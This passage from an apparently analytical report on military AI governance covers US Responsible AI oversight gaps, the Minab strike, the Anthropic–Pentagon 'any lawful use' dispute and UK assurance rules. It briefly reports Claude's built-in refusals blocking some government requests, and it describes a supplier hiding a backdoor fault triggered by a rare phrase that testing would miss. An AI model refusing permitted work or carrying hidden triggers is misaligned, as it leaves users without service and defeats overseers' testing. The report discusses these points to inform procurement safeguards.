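Until August 2025, the head of the CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary. The office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Hegseth later told to set up the Barrier Removal Board. That under secretary is therefore in charge of both the office that promotes Responsible AI and the body that can waive its requirements. The organisation may have changed again since. Soldier Systems Daily (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports Maven and is responsible for delivering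 such tools "at speed and scale".

The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Officials told GAO that the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

GAO found problems with both collaboration and staffing. The Responsible AI Working Council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and had trouble finding out what others did. The council now meets again, but GAO warned that it could lapse because no charter sets its role or how often it should meet. Under the 2021 memorandum,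 the pathway was supposed to settle the council's future role.

The division that runs the programme had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The 10 were supposed to include an AI ethicist. Officials thought the vacancies were unlikely to be filled while the office was being reorganised. With three people, the division has 126 reported uses of AI per person, and even with all 10 it would have about 38. The services do most of the work on individual systems, but they still need the division to answer their questions.

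By April 2026, the department had finished 35 of the pathway's 64 lines of effort, or 55%. Bureaucracy Times compared this with the department's own targets of 76% by the end of the 2025 financial year and 84% a year later. To meet the later target, the department would have had to finish another 19 in about five months, after finishing 35 in nearly four years. It also had no measure of whether finishing them made its AI systems more trustworthy.

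GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI system each.

| Question | Answers from the 10 |
|---|---|
| Has the organisation set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body? | 9 had |
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 said yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 had, 4 had not |
| Do any of the system's requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

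Oversight bodies were thus more common than the work they are meant to oversee. The last row doesn't prove that four systems lacked safety requirements, because requirements may address the same concerns as the tenets without mentioning them. But four offices had not identified any operational risks, so they had not taken the second step of risk management. Some also faced practical obstacles. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force reported that suppliers disclosed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models.

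GAO points out that ten systems can't represent all 378. The survey also ended in August 2025, five months before Hegseth's memorandum, so its results describe only the older regime.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both in an email but has completed neither. GAO also suggested that Congress consider requiring the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. Some of these problems are old. GAO (2022) found that the department had not clearly defined who was responsible for what in AI, and GAO later asked it to identify its AI workforce. In 2024 the DoD Inspector General found that the CDAO's own role was still unclear because its founding directive was in draft. The department has since finished the directive, so it does complete some of this work, though it can take years.

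### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, now a Palantir product, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The department had not published its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web,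 June 2026). The war began seven weeks after Hegseth's memorandum, but Maven is nine years old, and nothing published connects the memorandum to the strike.

It is therefore too early to say what caused the deaths. But if the press accounts are right, checks at the time of purchase could have caught only some of the reported failures.

| Reported failure | A check at purchase | What the check can't ensure |
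|---|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Feed the system records known to be old, and reject it unless it flags them | That anyone updates the records |
| Ignored warnings | Require the system to hold a target until a named person has answered any warning | That the person takes the warning seriously |
| Over-reliance on AI | Test analysts and software together at wartime pace, with planted errors | That commanders won't later demand a faster pace |

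An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the problem with old intelligence. Software can identify a building perfectly in an image and still pass on a database entry about what the building used to be. A buyer would catch this problem only by anticipating it and writing a requirement about the age of the data.

The risk also depends on the number of targets. A process that is right 99.9% of the time would make one mistake on average over 1,000 targets, and the chance of at least one would be 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). A buyer who expects ten targets a day might accept that error rate, but someone has to reconsider the decision when the number rises a hundredfold, long after the purchase is finished. The pace alone does not prove that people were careless. A single team handling 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, but 50 teams sharing them would have more than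 an hour per target.

Directive 3000.09 probably would not have helped, because it excludes systems that are not weapons and, by Amodei's account, a person makes the final decision. The "traceable" principle is more relevant. If the buyer had required a log of the age of the intelligence, the software's output, any warnings and who approved the target in each case, investigators could establish what role the AI played in Minab. People outside the department could learn from the findings only if investigators published them.

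## Supplier restrictions and "any lawful use" contracts

Many AI companies have a usage policy that limits what customers may do with their AI. An "any lawful use" clause overrides these limits by letting the buyer use the product for anything the law permits. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth ordered the US Department of Defense to put this clause into its AI contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its ban on two uses, and the resulting dispute has produced conflicting rulings from two federal courts.

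### Law, policy, contract and refusals

Four kinds of limit can apply to an AI system that someone has bought.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who can lift it | In the ministry's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, and states through treaties | The same bodies, usually slowly | Soldiers may not attack civilians |
| The buyer's policy | The buyer | The buyer, whenever it likes | Staff may use the software only in summer daylight |
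| Contract, including any usage policy | Supplier and buyer | Both together | The ministry may not connect the software to a weapon |
| The model's own refusals | The supplier, in training and design | Usually only the supplier | The software returns no marks for footage of towns |

Laws, policies and contracts work only if people follow them. If the ministry broke its contract by connecting the software to a missile, the software would keep marking vehicles, and the supplier could object only if it found out. A refusal takes effect immediately, even if the law and the contract allow the request.

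Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's usage policy for the US military as "a purely contractual limit". The company had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see the military's prompts.

A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them under an "any lawful use" clause, because the clause changes only the contract. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to make it suitable for the agency's work. A buyer concerned about refusals should therefore test for them. If a model answers all 299 realistic requests in a test, the buyer can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than 1% of such requests.

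### How the dispute began

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lethal autonomous warfare would include an AI system identifying a target, deciding that it meets the criteria for attack and launching the weapon itself.

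In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

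On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei to accept the clause by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might tamper with government technology. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum that justified the designation. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email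 to Amodei about a draft contract that same day.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had invoked two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California, a trial court | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from a 2011 defence act | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 procurement security act |
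| Source of the risk | "an adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "any person" who may sabotage or manipulate government information technology |
| Other orders in the case | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the 2011 law, which she read as covering covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over a contract. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but nobody disputed the company's evidence that it cannot access,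 alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department later focused on the risk that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The department conceded that no statute authorised his ban on contractors. Lin nevertheless confirmed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

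In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude under the 2018 law. His main reasons were that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing military operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. He held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views, and that prompt notice after the decision was enough. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

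The courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws, one of which covers "any person", including a supplier that is not an enemy. But they also reached opposite conclusions on free speech and fair process from much the same events. Lin, apparently describing the same military operation, found that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude but had done nothing to stop it, and that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

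Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements point to different threats. The text of the 2018 law gives the majority's reading some support, because it covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's operation. However, a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is very different from the saboteurs that the rest of the definition describes.

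On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

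### What other suppliers agreed to

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the company's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". A competitor's opinion is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work, but the reported agreement does suggest that a supplier can accept a broad contract and still negotiate technical limits.

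Lin's order does not give the terms of OpenAI's deal, but Hegseth's January memorandum required the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days. That period ended on 8 July, so any supplier that has signed since then should have accepted the clause, unless the department made an exception. Some of the suppliers' staff may disagree with the clause. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

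### The argument for the buyer

The case for "any lawful use" can be set out in four steps:

1. Decisions about military force and national security belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint, acting within the law.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Its restrictions could also make a system fail during an operation, or leave soldiers unsure whether they may use it.
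4. A government should therefore buy AI only if it can put it to any lawful use.

The first premise is the strongest, and Anthropic accepts it. Amodei wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The D.C. Circuit majority relied on the same idea, writing that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

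The second premise depends on whether the government has alternatives. If the ministry can buy similar software elsewhere, a supplier's refusal causes expense and delay but does not determine how the ministry fights. If only one company's product works, or if staff already depend on it, a refusal could greatly affect how the ministry fights. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which weakens the claim that Anthropic wanted a veto.

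Michael, however, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either prohibition. That would come close to a veto, because soldiers would have to wait for the company's answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy. Still, the ministry should never sign a contract that requires such a call, because commanders can at least plan around a fixed exclusion.

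The third premise conflates several kinds of risk. The D.C. Circuit majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A model's built-in refusals could cause something like this, but a contractual ban alone could not, and an "any lawful use" clause would not prevent it.

Contract terms create a different problem when their meaning is unclear. Suppose the ministry's supplier prohibits "lethal autonomous warfare". Every mark goes to an analyst for approval, so the ministry seems to comply. But if the analyst approves nearly all of them without looking, the supplier could reasonably argue that no human is making the decision. A commander who has to ask a lawyer about this during an operation has an operational problem, even if the software works perfectly.

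Tampering is the hardest risk to rule out. The department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the department approves it, using prompts that resemble real tasks. Someone hiding a fault could make the model misbehave only in response to a rare phrase that no tester would try. From three thousand clean answers, testers could conclude that misbehaviour is rare on prompts like those in the test, but they could not rule out such a phrase. Testing has this limit for every supplier's models, and the department conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The department therefore needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular if it was to single the company out.

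Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. A government can reasonably accept a known exclusion in return for a better product, as the Department of Defense did with Claude for about two years.

### The argument for supplier limits

The opposing case also has four steps:

1. The law lags behind what AI can do, so some lawful uses may be seriously harmful.
2. Suppliers know the limits of their own systems.
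3. A company may generally decline to sell something for a purpose it objects to.
4. A supplier may therefore exclude some lawful uses.

Surveillance is the best example for the first premise. Suppose the law lets an agency buy people's location records, and an analyst needs ten minutes to work out one person's habits from them. Doing this for a million people would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 80 analysts working for a year. For 300 million people, it would take about 25,000 analysts. No agency could afford surveillance on that scale, so lawmakers might never have banned it. AI could do the work with very few staff and no change in the law.

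This is a good reason to change the law, but a weaker reason to let a company fill the gap. A company's policy covers only its own customers, so the agency can go to a competitor. The policy also reflects the company's values, which may not be the public's. Another supplier might ban uses that most voters support, such as helping to defend an ally.

The second premise is partly true. Amodei told the department that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer that has tested a model for years will know about failures that a new customer would not expect. But Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so it may know little about how the model performs there. The department can test the model on its own tasks, and may then know more about those tasks than Anthropic does.

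The knowledge premise also supports only Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous weapons, not its prohibition on mass surveillance. The objection that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons should weaken as the model improves, but the objection to mass surveillance would get stronger, because a more capable model could monitor more people more closely.

Few people dispute the third premise in ordinary commerce, though Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that governments claim some power to override it. A supplier that declines a sale has no right to keep the customer. Anthropic accepted that the department could use another supplier, and Lin's ruling did not require the department to keep using Claude. The main legal dispute is over what else a government may do to a company that refuses.

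### A lawful use in snow

Both arguments are clearer when a use is lawful but the software is unreliable. Suppose the ministry wants to use its vehicle software in snow, where it wrongly marks 800 of every 10,000 civilian vehicles as military. No law forbids this use, because an analyst checks the marks and commanders need a second source before a strike. But analysts would miss 80 to 400 of these errors, depending on how attentive they are, and the ministry's limit is 10.

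Those who side with the buyer are right that this decision belongs to the ministry, whose officials answer to an elected government. But that authority does not make the software more accurate. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the ministry has permission to use the software but may still not know that it fails in snow.

The absence of a supplier restriction can also create operational risk. If the software keeps marking vehicles badly in snow, nobody may notice until someone has been hurt. If the supplier had designed it to return no marks in snow, the ministry would know it had lost the software's help and could assign analysts to check every vehicle by hand.

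The argument for supplier limits is stronger at first, because a supplier that trained its software only on summer footage has good reason to exclude snow. But the supplier may know nothing more about how the software performs in snow. Suppose the ministry films 299 civilian vehicles in snow and an improved version of the software gets all of them right. The ministry now has better evidence about snow than the supplier, and a permanent ban would block a use that meets the 1% limit.

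A ban on using the software in snow might also be too broad, because the software could still help find vehicles in hours of empty footage if analysts classified every vehicle themselves. The supplier could allow that and exclude only the use of the software's marks until it passes a stated test in snow. This protects against the known weakness without giving the supplier a lasting say over operations.

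Even under an "any lawful use" contract, the ministry could achieve the same result with its own policy forbidding untested uses unless a named official approves them. In principle this is better, because the person who decides is publicly accountable. But the ministry can drop its policy under pressure, and the US Department of Defense now has a board for waiving such requirements. A supplier's restriction is most valuable when the buyer's own controls are weak, but the buyer is also most likely to resent it then.

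### Evidence for each use

"Any lawful use" does not state a particular use, so no assurance case can cover it.

Suppose a defence ministry buys a general-purpose model under an "any lawful use" clause and plans to use it for 20 tasks, from translating messages to proposing targets. Showing that the model fails at a task less than 1% of the time takes 299 test cases with no errors. Covering all 20 tasks therefore takes 5,980 cases, or 23,920 if each task has four sets of conditions.

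One large mixed test would be cheaper, but its average could hide a high error rate on one task. A model that makes no mistakes on 19 of 20 equally weighted tasks but fails 10% of the time at proposing targets has an average error rate of only 0.5%.

The clause also moves work from the supplier to the buyer. A supplier can promise an error rate for software sold for one purpose, but no sensible company would promise that rate for every lawful purpose. The ministry should therefore keep a list of approved uses, each with its own test results, and ask the supplier to guarantee performance only for those uses. Adding a use would require new evidence and a new signature, even if the contract already allows it.

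Suppliers can help by disclosing what their systems do badly, but the dispute may discourage them. Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic increased when it insisted on restrictions that went beyond the law. Anthropic warns in its petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing the department's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A supplier could still report a weakness without banning the use, but it may hesitate if it thinks officials will see the warning as a first step toward refusal.

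The two sides also agree on more than their positions suggest. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. If the department replaces Claude with a model from a supplier that accepts any lawful use, it will be free of the contractual restrictions but will still have to find out what the new model can't do reliably.

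## Responsible AI in the British and other armed forces

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) makes its main instructions on responsible AI compulsory for its staff, whereas the American Toolkit is voluntary. The MOD's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) announced five ethical principles after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. The MOD's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) turned these principles into a directive, known as JSP 936.

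### The five principles and JSP 936

JSP 936 applies from early research until the MOD disposes of a system. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. It covers software that detects objects in surveillance footage, but not search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools. If the hypothetical ministry were British, the directive would cover its vehicle software.

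| Principle | A compulsory step | For the vehicle software |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Identify everyone the system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the impact on each group | Consider the farmers whose trucks it might mark as military |
| Responsibility | State who is accountable, and where people exercise control, for each agreed use | Name the person who answers for a wrong mark that an analyst approved |
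| Understanding | Work out what each group needs to know to deal with the system responsibly | Tell analysts that more than a third of the marks may be wrong |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Analyse the data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias | Check whether the errors fall mostly on one region's pickups |
| Reliability | Set performance targets for stated conditions and demonstrate them with a confidence that suits the risk | Set the 1% limit and test it on 628 vehicles |

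Testers must cover the full range of approved conditions and show that the system behaves safely outside them. The MOD would have to test how its software behaves in snow, for example, even if it planned to fly only in summer. After an update, testers must check the old behaviour as well as the new. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the MOD must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

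None of these steps comes with a number. A project sets its own targets, as it would under the NIST framework.

The directive's "must" requirements are also less binding than the word suggests. A cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. A team that can't meet a requirement has to assess the extra risk and plan how to comply. That is reasonable for a new technology, but it makes many of the duties closer to "comply or explain", with the explanations kept inside the MOD.

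The MOD has declined to list acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does, so almost any concept could pass with enough human control. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, the 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement". This could mean live supervision, or limits that someone sets in advance. The policy's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where defences may need to fire faster than a person can react.

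### Who owns the risk

A project team must assess the ethical risks at the outset and again after any material change. It rates likelihood and impact together on a five-level scale, and the rating determines who has to approve the project:

- **Critical or severe:** the second permanent secretary, one of the MOD's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister.
- **Major:** a body that oversees the whole department, such as its investment committee.
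- **Moderate or minor:** the part of the MOD that runs the project.

The rating measures residual risk on the assumption that the controls work as intended, which is a weakness. The ministry's software wrongly marks 100 civilian vehicles a month. Attentive analysts would miss 10 of these errors, and over-trusting analysts would miss 50. A team that assumed attentive analysts could in good faith give the project a moderate rating. No senior official would then have to review the project, even though that assumption is the one that most needs senior attention. Rating the project twice, with and without the analysts, would show how much the rating depends on them.

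The directive singles out AI in weapons, and novel or contentious uses of AI, for special attention. Whether these cases are referred to the MOD's AI policy unit still depends on their level of ethical risk.

Each part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD) also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). According to the MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 organisations have named one, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. The officers make sure their organisations have suitable procedures, training and routes for raising concerns. Every year, each organisation must send the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

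RAISOs do not test or certify systems. Project leaders manage most risks and pass the serious ones upwards. But when a system moves from developers to users, the directive requires the receiving organisation's RAISO to "understand and accept the risk of using the product". That is hard to reconcile with the MOD later describing the job as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". Someone who accepts a risk should be able to question the evidence, and an officer who covers a whole armed service can't do that for every system. The ministry would be better off with one named official to accept the risk of the vehicle software and another to check that the approval process works.

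### The Kainos workshops

In September 2024, the IT company Kainos described how it had applied the five principles in AI experiments with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research arm. At the start of a project, data scientists, engineers and user researchers met MOD specialists in an "ethics and harm workshop", guided by a data ethicist. They worked through the principles, listed possible benefits and harms, and suggested ways to reduce the harms. The team added selected measures to the project plan and repeated the exercise as it learned more about the system.

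Teams applied the principle of understanding by writing model cards, which described in language non-experts could follow what a model is for and where it fails. They drew on reliability when writing test plans and on responsibility when deciding where a person should enter the process. The workshops also covered misuse and unintended uses. For example, a participant discussing the vehicle software might have asked what a commander without enough analysts would do with unchecked marks.

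This is a plausible way to get from a principle to a control, but there is little evidence that it works. Kainos was describing its own work, named no system, and did not report how many harms the teams found or how many proposed measures they dropped. Its list of participants includes nobody from outside the project and the MOD, so the people a system might hurt had no representative. Kainos acknowledges that a team has to redo the work when somebody finds a new use for the system or builds it into a larger product.

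### What the officers reported

*Laying the Groundwork* summarises the RAISOs' first annual statements and describes the MOD's practice as being at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A few had set up AI centres, and a minority said they were not yet using AI.

In every statement, the most significant problem was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Some RAISOs relied on specialists who helped them on top of their main jobs. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and some lacked the experience to judge what suppliers were selling them. The MOD warned that this could lead to duplicated work, frustrated suppliers and tools that staff don't use.

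The report is candid about skills but contains almost nothing an outsider could check. It concludes that governance "matches the level of AI activity" without giving the number of AI systems, their risk ratings or any case in which an official refused a system. It is also the department's summary of its own officers' statements. The US review by GAO had limits too, but it counted unfinished tasks and empty posts.

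In December 2025, officials told their outside advisers that they wanted to refresh the policy, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). The advisers asked for clearer definitions of "AI assurance" and "Responsible AI", and for more attention to AI agents and to the ethical risks of not using AI. They also asked to meet more often, since their previous meeting had been in February. The Ministry of Defence states that the panel has no decision-making authority.

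Drawing on a freedom of information request, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the MOD leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. JSP 936 requires documents to state clearly when AI helped to produce them. Low-risk office tools are exempt, so the rule may not cover every policy paper. Where it does apply, the MOD will find it hard to know whether staff follow it without central tracking.

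The panel also discussed software that helps people choose targets. One concern was that AI could leave people less opportunity to influence the result, and members wanted users to have ways to disagree with the machine. Britain is developing such software for its Digital Targeting Web, an AI-enabled targeting and command system, according to Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) tells suppliers to "assume automation; prove trust" and to design for "machine-speed operations", with explanations and audit trails that nobody can alter. An audit trail will help investigators after a mistake, but it does not give an analyst time to object beforehand.

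### The AI Model Arena

The MOD can check suppliers' claims with the AI Model Arena, a platform for testing competing models on the same military task. The MOD's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, from November 2025, describes a pilot that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The Royal Navy had already tried side-by-side tests on a smaller scale. The Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence when supplier guardrails meet operational reality*.

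One of its competitions closely resembles the ministry's purchase. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026) invited suppliers to enter software that autonomous drones in a swarm could use to detect military objects. The first stage, from 16 September to 11 October, tested the models on a dataset. In the second, which ran until 30 October, suppliers were to work with military users and more representative data. A third stage is due in early 2027. The MOD judges suppliers on how their models perform as well as on their written proposals.

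When many products take the same test, some can pass by luck. Suppose 100 suppliers enter the ministry's test on 299 civilian vehicles, and every product has a true error rate of 1%. Each has a 5% chance of getting all 299 right, so about five will pass. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99% (1 − 0.95^100). In practice that chance would be lower because many of the products would misidentify the same blurry pickups, but the winner of a large contest will usually be less accurate than its score suggests. The ministry should therefore test the winner again on new footage, where a product with a 1% error rate would again have only a 5% chance of passing.

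The MOD plans more comprehensive tests before it deploys anything, and it presents the Arena as a first filter. It also predicts that automated evaluation will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". That seems unlikely for software that works with people, because an automated contest can count wrong marks but can't measure how many of them a tired analyst will approve.

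### Contracts that lag behind the directive

The Arena helps the MOD choose a product, but the contract determines what happens to it afterwards. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), by Di Cooke of the American think tank CSIS, argues that British contracts do not yet include specific terms to implement JSP 936's requirement that staff monitor AI throughout its life. The MOD's standard intellectual property conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents, and were written before anyone needed to settle who owns training data or model weights.

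Faster procurement makes the gap more urgent. Since April 2026, the MOD has bought software, AI and off-the-shelf products through a fast route that is meant to take three months, though it still has no separate route for AI. The previous average for contracts worth more than £20 million was 6.5 years. That average presumably includes much more complicated equipment, so the comparison overstates the time saved. Even so, three months leaves little time for a realistic trial with analysts.

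CSIS makes six recommendations:

1. Train procurement staff in AI, with more depth for those who manage riskier purchases.
2. Agree on a common vocabulary for describing and comparing AI systems.
3. Make the Arena permanent, and use its results as the baseline for monitoring after deployment.
4. Write standard clauses on data rights, changing supplier and the origin of components.
5. Pay for monitoring and retraining in the original contract, and state in advance what triggers a decision to retrain.
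6. Develop a market of outside assessors, with published minimum evidence for each risk level.

The fourth recommendation includes a useful addition to the ministry's contract. A neutral third party would hold copies of the model and its training data, so the buyer could recover them if the supplier went bankrupt or refused access. The ministry's own terms rely on the supplier to hand over the logs and footage and keep the software running for six months, so they would not help if the supplier no longer existed.

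The sixth would do the most to make compliance with JSP 936 checkable. Suppliers currently know that a major risk needs more evidence than a minor one, but not how much more. A published minimum would give suppliers a target and officials grounds to reject evidence that falls short.

CSIS bases its case on policy documents, a parliamentary inquiry and earlier research, and does not examine a purchase that went wrong. Its diagnosis is still credible, because the RAISOs themselves had complained about contract terms and scarce expertise. Its proposal that RAISOs decide on routine retraining needs more thought, because the MOD describes their role as neither operational nor technical and they already lack support.

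### Legal review under Article 36

Some military AI must also pass a legal review that no ministry can waive. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The protocol binds about 175 states, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and Ukraine. The United States has not joined it but reviews weapons under its own policy.

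The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows reviewers to approve a weapon with restrictions. A weapon that nobody could aim at a military target would be unlawful everywhere, but most others are lawful only in some conditions. For the vehicle software, reviewers would ask whether soldiers who relied on it could still distinguish civilians from military targets. The law sets no error rate, so the answer depends on test results and on what happens after a mark appears. Reviewers might reasonably reject the software for use in snow but accept it in summer daylight if an analyst checks the mark and a second source confirms it before any strike.

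Lawyers developed this kind of review for objects that stay the same. A rifle that passes will fire in much the same way ten years later, but software may respond differently to any given image after it is retrained. Reviewing every update would overwhelm the lawyers, but if they reviewed only the first version, their opinion would not cover the updated software.

For technical approvals, CSIS suggests distinguishing routine updates from material changes, such as a new operating environment. Legal reviewers could use the same distinction, but they would have to guard against gradual drift. Suppose the version they reviewed wrongly marks 0.4% of civilian vehicles, and each monthly update adds 0.05 percentage points. No single update would seem to create a new weapon, but after a year the error rate would be 1%, two and a half times the original. Testers would need about 265,000 civilian vehicles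 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting one month's change, but only about 3,000 to have the same chance of detecting the whole year's change. The ministry should therefore compare each version with the one the lawyers approved, not only with last month's.

It is also unclear whether the word "weapon" covers software that marks vehicles. The software doesn't fire anything, so a lawyer could call it an aid to intelligence. But the treaty also covers "means or method of warfare", and software that determines which vehicles an analyst looks at may be part of a method of attack. Alex Blanchard of SIPRI told the MOD's ethics panel that such systems shape targeting decisions, although a false output causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The panel's discussion also raised the point that AI used well before the choice of target can have an "invisible" influence on it. On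 that view, a review that starts at the missile would miss this earlier influence.

A cautious state could review any AI whose output regularly contributes to decisions to attack. That would add work, but otherwise the need for a review would depend on how carefully analysts check the AI's output, which can change from week to week.

Each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty does not require it to publish the results. In Britain, military lawyers carry out the reviews. The 2022 policy assures the public that the reviews are rigorous, but outsiders cannot compare a review with the evidence behind it.

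### NATO, Japan, Australia and Ukraine

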